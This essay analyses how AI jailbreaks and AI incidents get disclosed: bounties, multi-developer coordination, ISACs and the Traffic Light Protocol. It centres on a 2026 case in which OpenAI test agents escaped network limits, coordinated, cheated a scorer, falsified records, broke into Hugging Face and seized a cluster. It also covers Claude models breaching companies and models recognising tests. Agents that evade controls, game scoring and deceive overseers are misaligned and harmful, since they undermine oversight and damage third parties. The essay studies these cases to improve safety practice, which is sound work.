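Strict terms can also drive researchers away. One who refuses to sign them has no comparable way to report a jailbreak involving chemical weapons, and may post it publicly instead. A less scrupulous researcher could sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that a lack of well-paid channels could encourage such sales.

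### When several models share the flaw

Someone who finds a jailbreak and warns only one developer leaves the others exposed. FAR.AI's results suggest this could matter a lot, because attackers can move to whichever capable model has the weakest defenses. If the first developer fixes its model and publishes the details, it may send attackers to models that are still vulnerable.

The weapons bounties make this harder to avoid. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the bounties' terms don't clearly allow a finder to report the same jailbreak to a second company. When a company builds its product on someone else's model, an outsider also may not know whose model it is. Piao and colleagues recommend that these companies either pass reports on or tell researchers which developer to contact.

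One outsider can warn several developers at once. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in late July that their models had breached systems during its tests. All four cases came from one issue, which the companies disclosed separately, up to seven weeks apart. The issue wasn't a jailbreak, and the early disclosures may have done no harm to the companies that waited. But the first detailed disclosure of a shared jailbreak could expose every model whose developer wasn't ready, so the developers would need to agree on a disclosure date.

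Bieringer and colleagues argue that an independent body should oversee reports of AI security incidents, partly because it is often unclear who is responsible for a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar body to judge the severity of jailbreaks, tell all affected developers at once and set a limited period of secrecy. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, which already coordinates software disclosures among many vendors. FLARE-AI can succeed only if developers respond to the reports CERT/CC passes on.

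### Publishing over a developer's objection

People who find jailbreaks have a good argument against open-ended secrecy. A developer decides for itself how serious a jailbreak is, and may not want to admit that its safeguards failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that a written record of the danger could help someone sue the developer for negligence, which gives the developer a reason not to acknowledge the report. They have a stake in this dispute, since both look for jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, but the bounty terms they quote support much of their complaint.

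Developers have a good argument for delaying publication, because attackers can use a working prompt immediately, while a new filter takes time. Fable 5 returned with a new filter less than three weeks after the government's order, but that was an emergency with government involvement, so other fixes may take longer. Retraining a model can take months. Google says such fixes need long-term work, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

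If a jailbreak can't be completely fixed, waiting for a complete fix means never publishing the details. It makes more sense to set a deadline for publication and extend it if the developer is making progress. Before the deadline, the person who found the jailbreak should test reworded versions as well as the original prompt, since ChatGPT's defenses in 2023 blocked many known prompts but failed when the wording changed slightly.

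If a developer doesn't respond to a jailbreak report, the finder is justified in publishing that the flaw exists, which models it affects and when they reported it. This puts pressure on the developer and records that it was warned. The lack of a response is a much weaker reason to publish the prompt, because the people the prompt endangers had no part in ignoring the report. Readers may doubt a claim they can't test, particularly if the developer denies it. The finder could address these doubts by letting an independent tester run the prompt privately and publish the result.

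## Publishing dangerous model behavior

People use jailbreaks to make models misbehave, but a model can also do something dangerous that nobody asked for, and its developer may be the only witness. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models. Over the next six weeks, both companies and two outside research groups published accounts of the incident.

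OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each problem, an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that nobody could complete. They had already found a way to produce the flags by cheating, and most joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

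### Six weeks of disclosures

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by AI agents and says it doesn't know which model ran them |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical account |
| July 30 | Anthropic announces that its models broke into three organizations during tests |
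| August 5 | OpenAI describes events going back to May at Black Hat, a security conference |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a 38-page report, and METR and Redwood Research publish a 91-page one |

Hugging Face waited to publish until it had closed the flaws that let the agents in. Its first announcement seems to have done little to help OpenAI find the culprit. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intruder had taken its data. OpenAI's agents were still operating inside its network. On July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster, and a security alert led staff to investigate.

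On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face about them. This was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the break-in, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

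The two companies made the connection by comparing evidence privately. Hugging Face's public post contained no server names or other indicators. If the post had listed them on July 16, OpenAI might have recognized its own server three days before the agents took over the cluster. But Hugging Face may not have found the name by then, and publishing it could have cast suspicion on a company that was also a victim. A private message to OpenAI would have avoided that suspicion.

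The early accounts also contained mistakes. On July 21, OpenAI said the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions. METR later found that they mostly wanted to understand the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) still calls the search for solutions a primary cause, though it also describes agents that had the right flag and kept attacking because of the scorer. The difference matters to other developers because hiding a test's answers more carefully would do nothing about the motive METR describes, while removing the impossible tasks might address it.

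*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) argues that revisions like these don't mean public reporting failed, but that changing the claims silently would be a failure. OpenAI added dated updates to its July post, but anyone who reads only that page will still find the original explanation of the motive.

### Other developers check their own tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. In one, a model attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target and took several hundred rows of data. In another, a model uploaded malware to a public collection of Python software, and the malware stole credentials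 from a security company that downloaded it. The earliest case dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed any of the three.

Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* says that Anthropic began its search on July 23, had identified all three cases by July 24 and told the affected organizations on July 27. If each case took up a single session, about one session in 47,000 contained a case, so Anthropic was unlikely to find one by reading a small sample.

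Anthropic's response to OpenAI's July 21 post is good evidence that a general account can help other developers. The post contained no exploit code, indicators or transcripts, but Anthropic only needed to learn that agents under test could reach real systems without anyone noticing. If OpenAI had waited for its full report before saying anything, Anthropic might have started looking for similar incidents 36 days later, and its victims would have gone that much longer without a warning.

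Anthropic's cases had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with an outside company, which had set up the tests and mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. The models used no previously unknown flaws and showed no sign of trying to cheat. A developer that had read about OpenAI's cases and searched only for agents breaking out of a sealed environment could have missed incidents like Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

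Google and Meta later disclosed breaches too. Constantin traced these to the same issue in Irregular's tests as Anthropic's, so they were not repeats of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's announcement may still have helped bring them to light. Anthropic told its testing partner about its cases on July 27, around the time Irregular sent out its warnings. If Irregular was that partner, Anthropic's search could have prompted the warnings to the others, but Irregular might also have found the problem by itself.

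The security company Elastic used Hugging Face's later technical account to match each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. According to Elastic, its rules already covered these kinds of behavior, so the details helped customers check their defenses more than they revealed a new danger. Elastic had a product to sell, but its customers couldn't have compared the attack with their detection rules using only the July 16 announcement.

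### What attackers can learn

OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of cooperating agents, and its August report advises companies to treat such attacks as a credible near-term threat. Attackers can read that advice too, just as al-Qaeda's leaders took note of American warnings about biological weapons.

How much attackers gain from a report depends on what they lacked. Hugging Face had already announced that AI agents could break into a large technology company, so OpenAI's admission added little on that point. The August reports added a description of how the agents divided the work, and METR's view that together they achieved things they couldn't have managed alone. But the agents worked out that arrangement without instructions, so an attacker with a similar model might get it without reading the reports. OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate with other agents, so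 METR's description could be more useful to an attacker whose model lacked that training.

A capable enough model is probably harder to get than the idea for an attack. The model behind most of this attack was an internal prototype, which OpenAI has since shut down and locked away. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor told NPR, in a story republished by BTPM, that many criminal and state groups would have this level of capability "in a matter of months", because people can permanently remove the safeguards from downloadable models. If he is right, publishing in the summer gave defenders some time to prepare for attacks that most criminals couldn't yet carry out. Even without publication, attackers would probably have had the same idea once they had the models.

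The reports also explain what made the agents misbehave. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from that unsolved group. Agents were also more likely to take part if OpenAI let them reason for longer. Someone could use this to try to make a model misbehave, by giving it an impossible task and plenty of time. That person would still have to get past the safeguards on a public model, and anyone who can do that could ask the model directly to attack something. Developers gain more from the same facts, because they can remove broken tasks from their tests and teach models that it's acceptable to give up.

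Anthropic's breaches can't have been copied from the Hugging Face attack, because the first breach happened in April. Some of this behavior evidently arises even without publicity, wherever developers give capable agents hacking tasks and a way to reach the internet.

### When a model reads what people publish

OpenAI's agents read and acted on published material, although people who write incident reports usually imagine human readers. Once the agents could reach the internet, some studied the research paper and public code for ExploitGym, and others collected working credentials that people had carelessly left online. On July 19, agents found a recently disclosed flaw in one of OpenAI's machines, downloaded the published exploit and adapted it to that machine.

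The last of these is directly relevant to whether to publish exploit code. The agents had already found several unknown flaws themselves, so they might have succeeded without the published exploit. But it presumably saved them some work, and they didn't need a human attacker to choose it for them.

Agents can also use what other agents leave behind. In a separate test on July 19, agents running on a different model came across keys and code from the earlier activity in OpenAI's systems and used them to regain administrator access, without having to repeat the first group's discoveries. Nobody had published this material, but it shows why an artifact is dangerous when a model reads it.

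Published accounts can eventually reach models through training data. A later model trained on many accounts of AI agents that cheat and cover their tracks may come to treat this as normal behavior for an AI agent, which could make it more inclined to misbehave. It may also learn technical details, such as which records investigators check, that could help it hide what it did.

OpenAI explains the July incident much more by the rewards used in training than by what the model had read. In one training exercise, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead and received a high score, which made it more likely to cheat in future. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that this kind of cheating became more common as training continued. Rewards like these could produce the behavior even in a model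 that had never read about rogue AI, though such reading might have made the model learn it faster.

OpenAI plans to change the data it uses early in training. It will add more material about safe behavior by agents and filter out more of the synthetic data (text generated by AI) that could introduce or reinforce misbehavior. It doesn't estimate how much either measure will help. OpenAI describes the filter as covering synthetic data, so it wouldn't necessarily remove a newspaper article about the attack.

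A developer can filter an incident report out of its training data and still let people read it. Filtering won't work perfectly, because journalists and bloggers will retell the story and other developers may not filter it. Even so, the risk to future models is a better reason to filter reports than to withhold them. Anthropic's staff didn't know to look for similar incidents with their own agents until they read about OpenAI's.

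If stories influence later models, a publisher can also choose which stories to include. Some agents that found the message exchange refused to join. OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical" and another that recognized it as hacking and decided not to join. A report describing only the 700 attackers would leave out behavior that a developer wants its next model to imitate.

Training filters also can't stop an agent with internet access from looking up a report during a task, as OpenAI's agents looked up ExploitGym.

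### Tests that models know about

ExploitGym shows how a published test can lose its value. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. OpenAI says the cheat is easy to work out from the public code.

The same publication also misled the agents. The ExploitGym paper says that an agent must obtain the correct flag in the intended way, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the flag was obtained. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist, which didn't improve their scores. If they had simply handed in the flags, OpenAI could have recorded successes on tasks that nobody can solve. An alert researcher would have recognized those successes as cheating, so impossible tasks can help detect it. But they also gave the agents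 their main reason to break the rules.

Knowing the answers inflates a score for ability. A safety test can fail in another way, if a model recognizes it and behaves better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share q of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes a share t of the tests, the researchers will measure a rate of

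q(1 − t)

If a model misbehaves 4 percent of the time in real use but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes the test 20 percent of the time, evaluators would measure a rate of 3.2 percent. If later models had read about the test and recognized it 90 percent of the time, the measured rate would fall to 0.4 percent. The later models would look eight times as safe, even though they behaved the same in real use.

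Publishing details of an incident could affect how developers check that they have fixed the problem. After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks outside systems while working on ExploitGym tasks. It found that the safeguards and instructions in its public products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The models in that comparison presumably weren't trained on accounts of the incident. A future model may be, and it could then score well because it recognizes ExploitGym as the test on which OpenAI caught earlier models.

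To prevent this, researchers can publish what they tested and what they found but keep the tasks and scoring code private. That makes the results harder for outsiders to check. In the July case, outsiders could at least compare OpenAI's claims with the public version of ExploitGym, and the ExploitGym paper had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. Researchers could compromise by publishing a few sample tasks and retiring them from the real test.

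### What OpenAI held back

In its first post, OpenAI said it was releasing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened and what AI models could now do. It promised more detail on the vulnerabilities once its investigation was complete. It had good reason to wait, because some of them were in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages, and JFrog was still working on patches. By August 26, OpenAI had helped JFrog test the patches, and its report describes several of the flaws and how the agents used them. JFrog's customers still had to install the patches, and past experience suggests that many would be slow to do so.

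*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) collected questions that OpenAI's July account had left open. The August reports answered most of them at least partly.

| Question in July | Answer by August 26 |
|---|---|
| How strong were the barriers around the agents? | OpenAI described them and said the agents had used previously unknown flaws |
| What instructions and pressures did the agents have? | OpenAI described the impossible tasks and long time limits, but not the exact prompt |
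| How did the models differ from public ones? | They ran with fewer safeguards, and one was an internal prototype |
| Were there earlier warnings? | Yes, from late May |
| Will OpenAI's changes prevent a repeat? | OpenAI published a plan, which the outside investigators did not assess |

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, criticized the omission of the prompt and got no reply from OpenAI on that point. The wording could matter a great deal, because the agents' behavior would be less surprising if OpenAI had told them to succeed by any means than if it had told them to stay within the test. Publishing the prompt would probably give an attacker very little, since ExploitGym's standard prompts are already available.

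Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report contains no code and none of the messages the agents sent each other in the attack. Some of the most revealing evidence appears instead in OpenAI's shorter post from the same day, which quotes several of those messages and parts of the agents' reasoning.

The answer about earlier warnings is the most embarrassing for OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI's technical report says some of the early signals "could have" led to a faster response, while the accompanying post says they "should have". OpenAI may not have pieced this history together by July 21. Once it had, it had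 no security reason to withhold the history, because knowing the date of a missed warning doesn't help an attacker. Other developers can use the history to ask whether their own staff would have stopped the test.

OpenAI also withheld material to protect its intellectual property. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures about the length of the transcripts. A competitor might plausibly learn something about OpenAI's training methods from this material, but withholding it protects OpenAI's business and does nothing to keep attackers from learning how to hack. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

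### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, carried out the outside investigation. They worked at OpenAI for six days between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI defined the period they could examine, which ended on July 13, and they reviewed almost nothing from before July 7. That excluded the agents' activity in May and most of June, and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. Their agreement also barred them from judging OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned changes. OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public, apart from a general description of these terms.

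Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure is better evidence of how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. This criticism is strong because only OpenAI has described that takeover in any detail, so readers have to rely on its account of the events that were most damaging to it.

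OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in, supported the publication of their findings and would use the experience to improve future investigations. The researchers praised OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and for inviting them back twice when they still had questions.

Ajeya Cotra of METR said the team's view changed substantially over the six days of visits, and that they did not understand how the agents had organized themselves until the last day. A report written after the original two-day visit would have come out sooner but been much less accurate. Some of the delay until August 26 was therefore worthwhile, though OpenAI could have shortened it by giving the researchers more time at the start.

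The researchers had too much text to read themselves, so they used AI models to analyze it, including models similar to those in the attack. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning. The agents had also deliberately added small errors to the record. Greenblatt counts at least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the set, in which agents had falsified part of the record, though every case the team saw was an obvious trial run. These problems are a good reason to let several groups study the same records, which OpenAI's terms did not allow.

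METR also disclosed a conflict of interest that affects any investigation done at a developer's invitation. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. While drafting, the team knew that harsh criticism might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and it admits that this influenced some of its judgment calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

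Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects intellectual property as a reason for such limits. She points out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. Her comparison supports letting investigators see everything, but it doesn't mean they must publish everything they see. OpenAI could have let the team examine the whole two months and still asked it to paraphrase sensitive passages.

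### A choice the law left to OpenAI

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena examined laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to report "critical safety incidents". Each law lists four kinds, three of which require actual injury or other serious harm. The fourth applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to make it deceive, and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

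When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR has since shown that the agents falsified records to fool the scorer, which makes deception easier to argue, although they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The catastrophe condition is still the hardest to meet. It is also odd to decide whether it has been met before a company has to report, since regulators would need a report to judge that.

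European law leaves a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, but the prototype behind most of the attack was never on the market. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity.

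Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. This would supply the missing prompt. But the July records contained working exploits and other people's credentials, so publishing them in full would have given attackers far more than either August report did. It would also have put thousands of pages of misbehavior where future models could read them. A law could instead require only the instructions and a summary of the agents' actions.

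Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice first and a fuller report after the company has dealt with the emergency. OpenAI voluntarily followed roughly that order, and its first notice was enough to start Anthropic's search. Arnold and Llerena also point out that companies attract more scrutiny when they volunteer information than when they keep quiet, which gives the next developer a reason to say less. METR wants developers to log all such incidents and open the most serious to independent investigators, and The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress who supports mandatory reporting, said he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies don't have to report these incidents.

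## Sharing details only with vetted defenders

A developer that doesn't want attackers to read about an incident can send the details only to selected defenders, such as other developers, large customers and government agencies. If the details stay within that group, sharing them makes attacks less likely to succeed and doesn't teach the method to more attackers. The plan fails if a member leaks the details, and it does little for defenders outside the group.

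### How an ISAC works

Many industries share warnings through an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, a membership body for an industry's defenders. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) traces these centers to a presidential directive, which Bill Clinton issued in 1998. Banks, hospitals and water utilities are among the industries that now have one. Typically, a member that detects an attack sends a report to the center's staff, who check it, remove the member's name if asked, and pass it to other members. A hospital can then block an address used to attack another hospital an hour earlier.

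Each report carries a label that limits how far recipients may share it. The usual labels come from the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The table applies each label to the same invented report, in which a developer has discovered that instructions hidden in a software library made the developer's coding agent send customers' access keys to a stranger.

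| Label | Who may have the report | What the developer sends in this example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only | The full attack text and the affected customers' names, to one engineer at a second developer |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need to know | The attack text without customers' names, so that the engineer's colleagues can test their own agent |
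| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need to know | The library's name and the addresses that received the keys, so that clients can search their records |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of the attack and a rule for detecting it |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | What happened and how the developer fixed it |

The engineer who receives the RED version can't even show it to a manager, so it is of little use until the developer issues one that can be shared more widely. Only the developer can relax the label, and it doesn't have to use the labels in order. Customers need to replace their keys at once, so the developer should send out a CLEAR notice about that on the first day, while the attack text is still RED.

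If the sender of a GREEN report doesn't define the community that may see it, the community is everyone who works in cyber defense, so putting a working jailbreak under GREEN is close to publishing it. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) says that an ISAC's managers may pass an AMBER report to the members if the sender addressed it to the ISAC, but an ordinary member may not. The guide also says that the labels aren't legally binding. A sender who catches someone ignoring a label can stop sharing with them, but needs a separate contract to take them to court.

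### Why members hold back

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, by Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), models firms that can share what they learn about security. A firm that receives useful information can reach the same level of security for less money, so sharing can leave every firm better off. But each firm would do better still by accepting the others' information without sharing its own.

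A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Two firms, A and B, each want 10 units of protection. A firm gets one unit for every unit it spends, plus half a unit for every unit the other firm spends and shares. If both share and each spends x, then

x + 0.5x = 10

and each spends about 6.7. The table gives the spending in every case.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A spends 6.7, B spends 6.7 | A spends 10, B spends 5 |
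| A withholds | A spends 5, B spends 10 | A spends 10, B spends 10 |

A saves money by withholding if B shares. If B withholds, A spends 10 whether or not it shares, so even a small drawback to sharing, such as embarrassment or a lawyer's time, is enough to make A withhold too. Both firms then spend 10, although they could have had the same protection for 6.7.

Gordon and colleagues conclude that sharing needs an incentive. An ISAC could charge contributors less, or expel members who never report. In the example, A would stop withholding if B could detect it and cut A off. Withholding is hard to detect, because a firm with nothing to report looks the same as one that is hiding something. Anonymity makes members more willing to report, but it also keeps them from seeing who contributes, so the center's staff would have to track contributions.

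Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result. They model firms that compete for security-conscious customers and weigh the benefits of sharing against the damage if news of a breach gets out. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, whereas in the Gordon model, firms that share spend less. Sharing is also worth more to larger firms and in more competitive industries.

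This model suggests that leading AI developers have a lot to gain from sharing, because they are large and compete fiercely. But an AI developer's incident report can reveal how it trains its models, which competitors would like to know. OpenAI removed material from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack for that reason, and would presumably be at least as careful with a report meant for Google or Anthropic.

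### How much members share

Evidence on contributions comes mostly from government programs, and it is mixed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a 2023 review by the intelligence agencies' inspector general, which found that federal agencies shared threat information promptly and adequately but still faced barriers. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through CISA's automated exchange fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. The number of indicators is a poor measure of usefulness, since one large contributor can supply millions of addresses that soon go out of date, but a fall that large suggests that the exchange depended on very few contributors.

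It is harder to find out whether sharing prevents attacks. The closest measurement is probably by Ransbotham and colleagues, who found fewer alerts for flaws sold through vulnerability markets. That supports telling a limited group first, but in those markets the buyers paid for the information and the subscribers paid to receive it. An ISAC that relies on voluntary reports may do worse.

### What AI developers have set up

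The main arrangement among AI developers is an information-sharing agreement that member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, they can share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities such as helping with chemical weapons. The forum had already arranged for researchers at other firms to hear about some jailbreaks that Anthropic published.

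According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to test a model or improve a filter. This restriction should make a firm less afraid that a competitor will use its information to build a better product.

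In February 2026 the forum reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and details of security flaws, and in May it described the results as promising. It gave no count of reports and no example of an attack that sharing had prevented. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the forum will enforce it.

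The incidents of July 2026 give some reason for doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic are both members, and in May OpenAI had seen its agents using the internet without permission. But BTPM reports that OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. OpenAI may have told other members something earlier, and until July 20 it didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Still, if OpenAI had privately warned them in May that agents were getting around their restrictions, Anthropic could have started its search almost two months sooner, with almost no risk of helping an attacker.

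The US government has been slower to set up an exchange for AI. In January 2025 CISA (2025) released a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and vulnerabilities, what protections they have and what the agency does with the reports. The White House's AI Action Plan that July called for an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned this jointly to Homeland Security, the White House's cyber director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

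In February 2026, the AI-ISAC was still a "pre-decisional memo", and the CISA official in charge knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The official said the government didn't want to duplicate what companies had already set up. The center doesn't appear to have launched since. CISA's own role is also uncertain, because the agency is missing from public discussion of the president's new AI task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

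Another federal project has moved faster. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes a clearinghouse that checks vulnerability reports produced with AI and removes duplicates before they go to vendors. It could save vendors a lot of sorting, but it handles only software flaws, so companies still have to report incidents elsewhere.

### The law that protects sharers

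A company that shares details of an attack may worry that a customer will sue it, a regulator will punish it, or a court will treat its talks with competitors as collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks in the United States. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the act protects companies from liability for sharing threat information and defensive measures, gives them antitrust protection, and limits how regulators can use what they share.

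The act was due to expire in September 2025. It lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Congress has since extended it to December 11, 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's annual defense bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate hasn't begun debating its own version of the bill. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech.

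Short extensions make it hard for a company's lawyers to approve an exchange that will run for years. It is also unclear how much of an AI incident the current act covers. A server address used in an attack is plainly threat information. A jailbreak might count as a way of defeating a security control, but an account of a model that misbehaved without an attacker fits less easily under the act. A developer can rely on a contract for confidentiality, as the Frontier Model Forum's members do, but a contract between two companies doesn't stop a third party from suing.

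### Project Glasswing

The largest recent trial of restricted access involved a model rather than a report. According to the think tank CNAS (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

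By mid-2026, VulnCheck had traced 126 published CVEs to the project's 23,019 reported findings and confirmed attacks on one of them. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that people had exaggerated the danger, but supporters of restricted access could take it as proof that the restrictions work. The number is too small to establish either claim.

At VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 new CVEs, 126 ordinary CVEs would include about 1.8 exploited ones on average, and the chance of one or none would be nearly half. If Glasswing had halved the risk, that chance would be about 78 percent. A single exploited flaw is therefore unsurprising whether or not the project made any difference.

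It is also too early to judge. VulnCheck notes that attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, and Anthropic launched its public ledger of findings only in May. Attackers will probably use some of the 126 flaws later.

The 126 published flaws are also only about half a percent of the findings. VulnCheck tracks exploitation by CVE, so its figures can't show whether attackers have used any of the rest. If vendors had mostly patched the published flaws before announcing them, those flaws would be less attractive to attackers than the unpatched ones still secret.

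A better test would measure how often attackers exploited a flaw between the day a Glasswing partner learned of it and the day its patch came out. If this was rare, and no more common than for similar flaws known only to their finder, the group was probably keeping the details secret. Anthropic and its partners would have to supply the dates. Even a good result would apply only until attackers got a comparable model from somebody else.

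### When a member leaks

Since 2008, Microsoft's Active Protections Program has given security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases the patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. In March 2012, exploit code for a flaw in Windows' remote desktop feature appeared on a Chinese website within days of the patch. Luigi Auriemma, who had discovered the flaw, recognized part of the code as data he had written for his private report. Microsoft later expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking its confidentiality agreement.

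A second suspected leak concerns the SharePoint attacks of July 2025. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, which belongs to the program, told Reuters that Microsoft had notified members about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit them on July 7, a day before it released its first patches. Attackers soon found ways around those patches. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a member had leaked the details.

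A leak would explain the timing well, but the attackers may instead have found the flaws themselves. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so people knew one was possible. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a conclusion. In August 2025 the company stopped giving proof-of-concept code to members in countries that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China. Those members now get a written description when the patch comes out.

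The risk of a leak grows quickly with the size of the group. If each of n members independently has a probability q of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each member has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking the details, a group of six has about a 6 percent chance of a leak, and a group of 100 has about a 63 percent chance. In practice, some members are more likely to leak than others, and a careful sender can leave out the riskiest ones. But the added risk from a larger group is still a good reason to send a working jailbreak only to developers whose models it affects, and to send everyone else a description.

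A leak from a trusted group can be worse than publication, because defenders outside the group don't know they need to hurry. The SharePoint attackers had almost two weeks before the full patches arrived. If Microsoft had published a warning when it first notified its partners, some customers could have disconnected their servers from the internet, though other attackers would have started looking for the flaws.

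### Defenders outside the group

Small companies may not have the money or staff to join an ISAC. Under CISA's guide, a company that pays an outside firm to handle its security also needs the sender's permission to forward an AMBER report to that firm, even if nobody at the company can understand the report. Volunteers who maintain open-source software may also be left out, even when the flaw is in their code, because they have no lawyer to review a confidentiality agreement.

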